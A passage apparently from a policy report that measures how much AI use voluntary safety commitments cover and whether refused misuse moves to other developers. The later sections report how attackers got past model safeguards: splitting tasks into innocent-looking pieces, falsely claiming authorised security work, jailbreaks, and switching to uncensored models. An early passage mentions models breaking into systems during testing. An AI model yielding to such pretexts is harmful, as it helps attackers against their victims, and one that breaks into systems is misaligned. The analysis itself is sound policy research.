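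### The warning from Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a similar approach for longer. In 1984 a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the whole industry fell. By the end of the decade the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had adopted the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to subscribe to its principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to neighbours. Members assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association required no independent verification and did not expel companies for falling short.

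King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, examined which firms joined the programme and whether members' environmental performance improved faster than that of other firms. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to follow chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, which included years before and after the programme began. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and industry would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

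Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were larger firms and those with well-known names. After joining the programme, members did not improve faster than non-members, and the estimates suggested that they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox's explanation is opportunism. A dirty firm has the most to gain from a better reputation, and without inspections or expulsions it could get one with little effort. One objection is that plants report their own releases, so members might look worse because they reported more honestly than others. Another is that members could have started with harder problems. The study tracks changes within the same plants over time, which weakens the second objection but does not remove it.

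A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher result. It estimated that US chemical plants owned by firms in Responsible Care released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms. The study covered 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the kinds of firm that chose to join. Responsible Care later added outside certification, so neither study shows how the programme has worked since.

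Sanctions seem to affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade associations' programmes and found that a forestry programme with a credible threat of expulsion did not attract dirtier firms the way Responsible Care did. Four programmes in different industries are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion from their other differences, but the result is what club theory predicts.

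### Which AI regimes share the weakness

The Accord resembles early Responsible Care in its origins. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models reached or broke into systems they were not supposed to touch. Three of its signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed that such incidents occurred during testing, and companies in that position need to restore trust. These disclosures do not show that the three are the worst performers, because a developer that never looks for such incidents has none to disclose.

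The Accord improves on the chemical programme by requiring an outside auditor. The value of this requirement depends on details the companies have not yet settled, such as who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company reads its report. Forest certification addresses the first problem by accrediting auditors. The Accord appears to let a company hire any firm it likes, and an auditor that fears losing the contract has a reason to be lenient.

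King and Lenox's criticism applies least to the EU Code. A company that signs the Code and then ignores it is still subject to the AI Act, and the AI Office can request documents from it and fine it. A careless developer therefore cannot count on getting the Code's benefits without following it. But enforcement began only in August 2026, and the Commission has not yet shown how strictly it will treat a large signatory. The signatories are also the developers the regulator can reach most easily, since most have offices, customers and lawyers in Europe.

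The government is also closely involved in China's commitments. The alliance's secretariat belongs to a state institute, and Chinese regulators can order a domestic company to change a product whether or not it has signed anything. This makes a company's signature hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot easily tell which of its actions are voluntary and which its regulators would have required anyway.

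Critics of Responsible Care could check the programme against a public inventory of each plant's emissions, which the law required members and non-members alike to report. Researchers could not repeat King and Lenox's test on the five AI regimes today, even with a full list of signatories, because the comparable evidence about AI models is mostly in developers' own logs.

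## How much AI capability and use the voluntary regimes cover

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, but a list of them gives OpenAI the same weight as Magic, an American start-up. *Coverage* instead measures the share of AI capability or use that comes from a regime's participants. The result depends heavily on what counts as a share of AI.

### The coverage formula

Let *w*ᵢ be developer *i*'s share of the world's AI, so that all the shares add up to 1. Let *p*ᵢ be 1 if the developer participates in the regime and 0 if it is an outsider. Coverage is the sum, over all developers, of one multiplied by the other:

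*C* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

(In the club-theory inequality above, *C* stood for a cost.) This formula gives a strict regime and an empty one the same score if the same companies sign. To correct for that, one can give each participant a *depth*, *d*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, for the strength of its commitments. Depth-weighted coverage is then

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

Suppose three developers supply all the world's AI, and the two larger ones join a regime. The shares are invented, but the depths are real scores from Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), where the best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%.

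| Developer | Share *w* (invented) | Participant *p* | Depth *d* | *w* × *p* | *w* × *p* × *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.85 | 0.249 |

The regime covers 85% of the AI, but its depth-weighted coverage is only about 0.25. If developer C joined with a framework as weak as B's, coverage would rise to 100%, but depth-weighted coverage would rise by only 0.027. If B instead improved its framework to match A's, coverage would not change, but depth-weighted coverage would rise by 0.04. A regime that advertises its number of members can therefore increase its depth-weighted coverage less by adding a member than by getting an existing member to strengthen its framework.

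Depth-weighted coverage is useful for comparing regimes, but it does not measure how much harm they prevent. Using it that way assumes that protection grows in proportion to the strength of a commitment. A developer that tests its models for hacking skills but ignores biological weapons may get a middling score while offering no protection against them.

### Counting the leading developers

The Seoul commitments are the best regime to try the formula on because they have both Chinese and non-Chinese members. It is reasonable to set *p* either generously, by counting every signatory, or strictly, by counting only the twelve that had published a full safety framework by December 2025, since publishing one was the main promise.

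A capability index gives each model a score, but the scores don't measure shares of the world's AI capability. If one model scores 50 and another 25, their developers do not hold two-thirds and one-third of it. It is simpler to pick the developers near the top and weight them equally.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, selected nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It relied partly on their ranking on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. It also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. All except Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed at Seoul, so coverage is seven of the nine companies, or 78%.

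Two of the nine companies, Mistral and DeepSeek, might not have qualified on capability. Mistral was the only European company, and DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. Without them, six of the seven, or 86%, had signed. The strict count is five of seven, or 71%, because Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework in mid-2026.

These percentages depend on how long the list is. Adding Moonshot and Xiaomi, two Chinese developers that did not sign, would lower the 86% to 67%. Arena's votes also measure how much people like a model's answers, which is a poor guide to whether the model can break into a computer network.

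### Computing power

Developers need chips to train and run models, so computing power is a rough guide to how much AI a company can produce. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025. Measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) 0.62 million.

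OpenAI's figure is one of the more certain estimates, because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch could use that to estimate the number of chips. Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses, so the 90% interval for DeepMind is wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The estimates for the five companies add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. All five signed at Seoul and published frameworks, so the generous and strict counts are the same. The world total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but data centres take time to install them. The five companies used 31% of the total if every chip sold was already running, 38% if installation takes three months (about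 16 million running), and 51% if it takes six months (about 12 million running).

These figures are a lower bound on the Seoul regime's coverage because they leave out the other fifteen signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon. They also understate how much of the most advanced AI the regime covers. Many of the world's AI chips rank posts, choose advertisements or process images for companies with no interest in building a frontier model. The formula counts this work as uncovered, even though no safety framework was meant to govern it.

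A better denominator would include only the developers of advanced models, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) did not yet cover the leading Chinese laboratories, so those laboratories' share of the remaining chips is unknown.

Coverage is higher when measured by who owns the computing power. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all of them except Oracle signed the Seoul commitments. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributed about a quarter of the world total to Google alone. But Amazon's safety framework applies to Amazon's own models. If an outsider trains a model on rented Amazon chips, Amazon's signature does not oblige the outsider to test it.

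The share of computing power that the voluntary regimes cover could rise even if no new companies join. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs keeps growing a third faster than the total. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch doubted that this pace could last because chip production would eventually limit it.

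### Requests, tokens and users

Traffic more closely reflects what people do with AI. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, publishes each company's share of requests. The shares below are for the week beginning 19 October 2026.

| Developer | Share of requests | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.5% | Outsider |
| Google | 20.1% | Signed, framework published |
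| OpenAI | 18.5% | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | 10.7% | Signed, no framework |
| Anthropic | 5.5% | Signed, framework published |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 4.7% | Outsider |
| Mistral | 2.0% | Signed, no framework |
| MiniMax | 2.0% | Signed, no framework |
| Tencent | 1.8% | Outsider |
| All others | 8.3% | Mixed |

OpenRouter's text summary leaves the name beside 20.1% blank, but it is almost certainly Google. The six named signatories account for 58.8% of requests. The true share for all signatories is between 59% and 67%, depending on how many of the "others" signed, or between 44% and 52% on the strict count.

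Coverage is lower when use is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Among the ten models that handled the most tokens over one week in late October, signatories' models accounted for 45% of the total, and two versions of one DeepSeek model for 43%. The ranking can change quickly. A free model from MiniMax, a signatory without a framework, reached fourth place after its token use grew more than tenfold in a week. Without that model, the signatories' share would have been 38%.

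OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare many models and can switch between them easily, so cheap and free models probably do better there than elsewhere. The figures also leave out a large amount of use, because they exclude people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's most used model on OpenRouter, processed about 9 trillion tokens there in the week. *State of AI*, a study by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reported that OpenAI's whole API had averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day a year earlier.

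The model in third place over thirty days, Space Bunny Alpha, had its author listed only as "stealth". Companies sometimes test an unreleased model under a false name, and outsiders cannot assign a value of *p* to a developer whose identity is secret.

The signatories' share would be larger if measured by number of users. Epoch's September article put the users of OpenAI's products at around a billion. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population, a little over 900 million people, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The two numbers are hard to reconcile, since many people use only Gemini or DeepSeek, but OpenAI may count users of every age, and Microsoft may miss some users. Either way, OpenAI alone evidently reaches a large majority of the world's AI users.

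Countries vary enormously around the average. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share by country in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek is not a Seoul signatory, so the signatories' combined share in each country can be at most the remainder.

| Country | DeepSeek's share | Most that signatories could have |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 11% |
| Belarus | 56% | 44% |
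| Cuba | 49% | 51% |
| Russia | 43% | 57% |

Use of DeepSeek remained low in Europe and North America, and Microsoft estimated that it was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft attributed the higher use in Africa to a free chatbot that requires no credit card, open weights, and promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. American services face restrictions in most of the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. American companies' refusal to serve a country can therefore lower a voluntary regime's coverage there.

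Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from its own products, then adjusts for access to devices and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*). The estimates are least reliable where few people use a Windows computer. The figure for China implies very little use of other domestic chatbots, so it probably depends on which products Microsoft counted.

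Most of the traffic outside the Seoul regime falls under another regime. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed China's own commitments. Counting developers that have joined either regime raises coverage of OpenRouter's requests to at least 90%. Few widely used models now come from a company that has made no commitments, though the two sets of commitments differ.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Downloads are the only public measure of how far models spread to other people's computers, and the evidence on them is the most limited. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026), a post on a website for software developers, reports that Stanford University's AI institute found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models for 15.8%. It also reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular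 purpose) were based on a Chinese model.

If every American model came from a signatory and every Chinese model from a non-signatory, signatories would have 48% of the two countries' combined downloads. Both assumptions are partly wrong, because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese signatories and some American publishers of open-weight models never signed. Two-thirds of all downloads, including Mistral's, also fall outside the two countries' totals. The 48% is therefore a rough guess, and signatories' actual share could be much higher or lower.

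Download counts can overstate use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, or understate it, because a cloud provider may download a model once and serve it to a million people. A company's signature to a voluntary regime also covers less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a framework can do little once the weights are released.

### Why the answers differ

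| Basis | Date | All signatories | Only those with a framework | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven leading developers, weighted equally | April 2026 | 86% | 71% | Too high, because the list is short |
| Computing power in use | December 2025 | At least 38% (31–51%) | At least 38% (31–51%) | Too low, because many chips do unrelated work |
| Requests on OpenRouter | October 2026 | 59–67% | 44–52% | Probably too low, because most ChatGPT use is missing |
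| Downloads of American and Chinese models | 2024–25 | About 48%, very uncertain | Unknown | Direction unclear |

The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and all of the leading American ones signed, so coverage is high when measured by counting the leading companies. A software developer who wants a cheap model for a routine task can choose from far more suppliers, many of them Chinese companies that did not sign. Measures of coverage therefore include more non-signatories as they move from the best models toward ordinary use. Computing power is an exception only because the total includes so much computing unrelated to chatbots.

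The best measure of coverage depends on the harm. Some abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, are limited to the most advanced models and appear first at a few companies, so the most relevant measure is how many of the leading companies are covered. A scammer who needs fluent emails can use a model that is years old, so traffic and downloads are better measures for that risk. Roughly half of each may involve models from companies outside the regime or from signatories that never published a framework.

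### How strong the commitments are

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two of them scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

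Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The low scores are therefore not entirely due to an impossible standard, because at least one company has already achieved each score that makes up the 54%.

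The frameworks were weakest in the areas where outsiders most need precision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

A low score is stronger evidence about a company's documents than about its conduct. Stelling and colleagues warned that a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. A company can also fall short of its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The method also gives credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to matter. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came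 third. Anthropic's scores are for a May 2025 text that the company replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Seven independent experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and whistleblower protection. They gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

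| Developer | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety index grade and points (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
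| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No framework | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | F (0.33) |

Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, scored higher than the signatories xAI and Mistral. Signing is therefore a poor guide to a company's safety practices, at least among the low scorers. However, the reviewers attributed Alibaba's grade largely to Chinese regulation and criticised the company for leaving safety strategy to the government.

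The index has several weaknesses as a measure of depth. Companies gain points for keeping to the Seoul commitments and for signing the EU Code, so the index partly counts the same membership as *p*. They also gain points for answering the institute's survey, which only five of the nine did, and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models well. The section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so its rough agreement with Stelling and colleagues is not independent confirmation.

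The institute's position on AI is another reason for caution. It has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair, because testing a model on its own misses safeguards that a business adds later. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no framework, since a company can write one whether or not it releases its weights.

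According to both assessments, companies can weaken their pledges after joining a regime. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. A regime's depth can therefore fall while its membership and coverage stay the same.

### Real coverage after weighting for depth

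The formula uses each developer's framework score as its depth, or zero if the developer has published no framework. For requests on OpenRouter, Google contributes 20.1% × 0.20, OpenAI 18.5% × 0.33 and Anthropic 5.5% × 0.34, for a total of 12%. The total would be at most 14% if every developer among the "others" had a framework as good as G42's, the highest score among the remaining companies. The same calculation gives about 10% for computing power and 18% for the seven leading developers.

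Depth-weighted coverage depends on the scoring as much as on the companies. Dividing each company's points on the safety index by 4.3 and using the result as its depth doubles coverage of OpenRouter's requests to 25%. The institute's experts gave Anthropic 62% of the maximum, while Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 34%. Neither score is wrong, because the first covers the company's whole record and the second a single document. But a claim that a regime covers "a quarter" of AI in depth means little without the source of the scores.

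The formula also gives companies outside the regimes a depth of zero, though they may take some precautions. Crediting DeepSeek's and Alibaba's practices on the safety index's scale would add only about 4 percentage points to the 25%, so this simplification matters less than the choice of scorer.

### What public data leave out

The measures of use all exclude activity inside the laboratories. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and traffic figures don't include the research half. Employees and automated agents may use a model for months before its release, and some severe risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could arise during that time. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company. Outsiders can't tell how much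 internal use any framework governs in practice.

There is no public record of how people use models on their own machines. Download counts do not show whether anyone used a file, how often, or how many copies they passed on. OpenRouter excludes requests that customers mark as private from its published rankings, so the rankings omit some of the most sensitive uses of hosted models.

The formula's largest gap is compliance. *p* records whether a developer signed and *d* records the strength of the text, but a complete version would also need a term for the share of its promises that each developer keeps. Outsiders can check a few of these promises, such as whether a framework exists, but not whether a company ran a particular test or ignored its result. California's SB 53 may improve the evidence because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework,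 though Stelling and colleagues noted that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

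## Whether misuse moves to developers outside the regime

About half of the requests on OpenRouter go to developers that have published no safety framework, so a user whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away still has many other suppliers. This supports a general objection to company rules, which is that refusals prevent little harm because a refused user can easily switch to another model that is good enough for the purpose, just as loggers kept out of one forest can move to the next.

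### How easily a refused user finds another model

Some suppliers advertise models that do not refuse. The security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and Alger (2026) reported more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. Many users probably wanted lawful fiction or adult chat, and download counts, which include downloads by programs, can overstate use. The figures still show that such models are easy to find.

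In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Newer Chinese models resist crude requests better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, and that even the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although the test did not check whether the answers were correct.

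Two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so its results do not cover any extra filters on Z.ai's hosted service. People who download the weights can also weaken the trained refusals, so CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

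The supply of unrestricted models may not keep growing, because some developers outside the regime have begun to restrict their models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had released its newest flagship without the weights. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. These restrictions don't affect models people have already downloaded.

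### Whether the other model is good enough

The *capability lag* is the time outsiders need to match what participants' models can do. Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models instead. This is a rough substitute because OpenAI, a participant, has published open weights, and Alibaba, an outsider, keeps some of its models closed.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months in general ability, measured by an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They then averaged the number of days between the two dates.

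To decide what counted as "significantly better", they randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and when they instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

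In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured hacking ability directly. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require deep expertise. It then matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by five.

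The institute also ran each model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, the institute estimated a lag of four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
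|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the US estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The two figures differ for the same model, which suggests that the choice of tests matters at least as much as any recent trend.

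Several findings suggest that the true lag is longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a published test. Z.ai, for instance, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private. Epoch AI also noted that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, so its comparison omits them.

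A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. When testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so with an average of 20 of the flaws.

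How far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, trails other models depends on the test. Anthropic found that it nearly matched Mythos, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts against 14%. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

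The lag matters only for misuse that needs the newest abilities, so it offers little protection against scam emails.

### Training on participants' outputs

Developers outside the regime may catch up partly through distillation, which means training on the outputs of participants' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee also wants penalties for such extraction, so it has a stake in this conclusion, and nobody outside the laboratories can easily measure how much a developer gained this way.

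Developers do catch people trying to distill their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the only one involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation. If distillation is common, a participant that releases a strong model also helps developers outside the regime catch up sooner, and Anthropic's 2025 restrictions on accounts and ownership may do more than its models' refusals to keep those developers behind.

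Refusals may still limit what developers outside the regime can learn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could help explain the model's weakness in exploits. A model trained on another's answers may learn little about subjects the other refuses to discuss. This is a hypothesis, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking skills.

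### Switching costs and what attackers choose

Switching models is cheap. At advertised prices, the simulated network attack cost UK AISI about $85 per run with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Switching can also be technically easy. ARTEX, a free program that directs an AI model through a break-in, can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

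Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs that hackers accidentally left exposed, describes an attacker who gave up on a model that refused a task and switched to an uncensored version, which did it without question.

But many attackers have used hosted Western models even though alternatives existed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's account in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, the AI performed 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm.

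GTG-1002 could have used DeepSeek's open-weight models, where Anthropic could not have monitored it. It may not have done so partly because those models were less capable. In CAISI tests published two months earlier, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The pattern continued in 2026. Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it, and targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets a banned attacker return to the same developer under someone else's name, so the attacker doesn't need a model from a developer outside the regime.

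Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, describes four more groups active between May and August. They worked in different languages and mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. All four got past the safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. The trade in "criminal AI" depends on the same suppliers. ThreatDown (2026) found that most such products were jailbroken mainstream models, resold access to them, or scams.

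These attackers had little reason to leave, because the participants' models were stronger and a false claim was often enough to get past their refusals. Their behaviour counts against the idea that misuse moves quickly to developers outside the regime, but it does not show that the participants' rules worked.

The evidence also overrepresents hosted models because of how researchers collected it. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported Talos' finding that hackers use mostly closed models. Talos studied logs from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so the finding is weak evidence about attackers who run their own model. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied had left their servers open to the internet, and more careful groups would not appear in its data.

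More recent cases involve DeepSeek. In August, Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malicious software. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that Vapor Panda, a China-linked group, used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in less than a fortnight from 17 October, relying mainly on DeepSeek and also on another commercial model. Neither case shows that the hackers had tried an American model and been refused. DeepSeek had improved by then and cost far less, which could also explain the choice.

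Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The attackers it caught used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable had been on general sale for only about two months of the period, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. But it suggests that some misuse may move to a participating developer's older models before it moves to developers outside the regime.

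### Three ways that suppliers' safeguards combine

Whether one unrestricted supplier undoes everyone else's restraint depends on the kind of harm. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the resident who builds the lowest stretch. He contrasted such *weakest-link* goods with goods that depend on the total of everyone's contributions, and with *best-shot* goods, which depend only on the largest contribution.

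Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied similar categories to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox could spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. Every country's greenhouse gas emissions add to the same total. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world.

Help with a novel biological weapon is closest to a weakest-link problem. One success could be catastrophic, and the person building the weapon needs help from only one model, so refusals by nine capable suppliers achieve little if a tenth agrees. A careless supplier adds no danger, however, if its model doesn't know enough to help. Refusals by the leading developers therefore protect the public until an unrestricted model becomes capable enough to help.

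Each scam in a mass fraud harms its own victims, so a developer that blocks some scams reduces the total harm even if others block none. Suppose scammers send 80 requests to strict developers, which refuse 90% of them, and 20 to a lax developer, which refuses 10%. The developers refuse 74 requests in total. If half of the scammers refused by the strict developers then try the lax one, the number of scams prevented falls to about 42. If all of them do, it falls to about 9, about as few as if every developer were lax. Displacement can thus turn an additive risk into something close to a weakest-link risk, where the total harm depends mostly on the least strict developer.

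The risk from a tool that finds unknown software flaws depends most on the leading developers, because their access decisions determine whether defenders or attackers get it first. Defence is also partly a best-shot problem, because a single team with the strongest model can find a flaw in a widely used program and repair it for everyone. Once outsiders' models can find the same flaws, any unrepaired system faces the weakest-link problem. The risk from a tool that only exploits well-known flaws is more like the risk from fraud, since many models can already do the work.

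### A model of the delay

The premises can be put into a simple model. Suppose participants refuse *n* harmful uses a month, a share *s* of the refused users succeed with another supplier anyway, and outsiders need *L* months to match the participants' models. The number of harmful uses prevented during the lag is

*P* = *n* × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Nobody has measured *n* or *s*, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the participants refuse 10 uses a month (*n*), a quarter of those succeed elsewhere (*s*), and the lag is four months, then they refuse 40 uses in total and 10 of them succeed elsewhere. That gives *P* = 10 × 0.75 × 4 = 30.

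| Change from the base case | Uses prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Only 5 refusals a month | 15 |
| Half succeed elsewhere | 20 |
| Nine-tenths succeed elsewhere | 4 |
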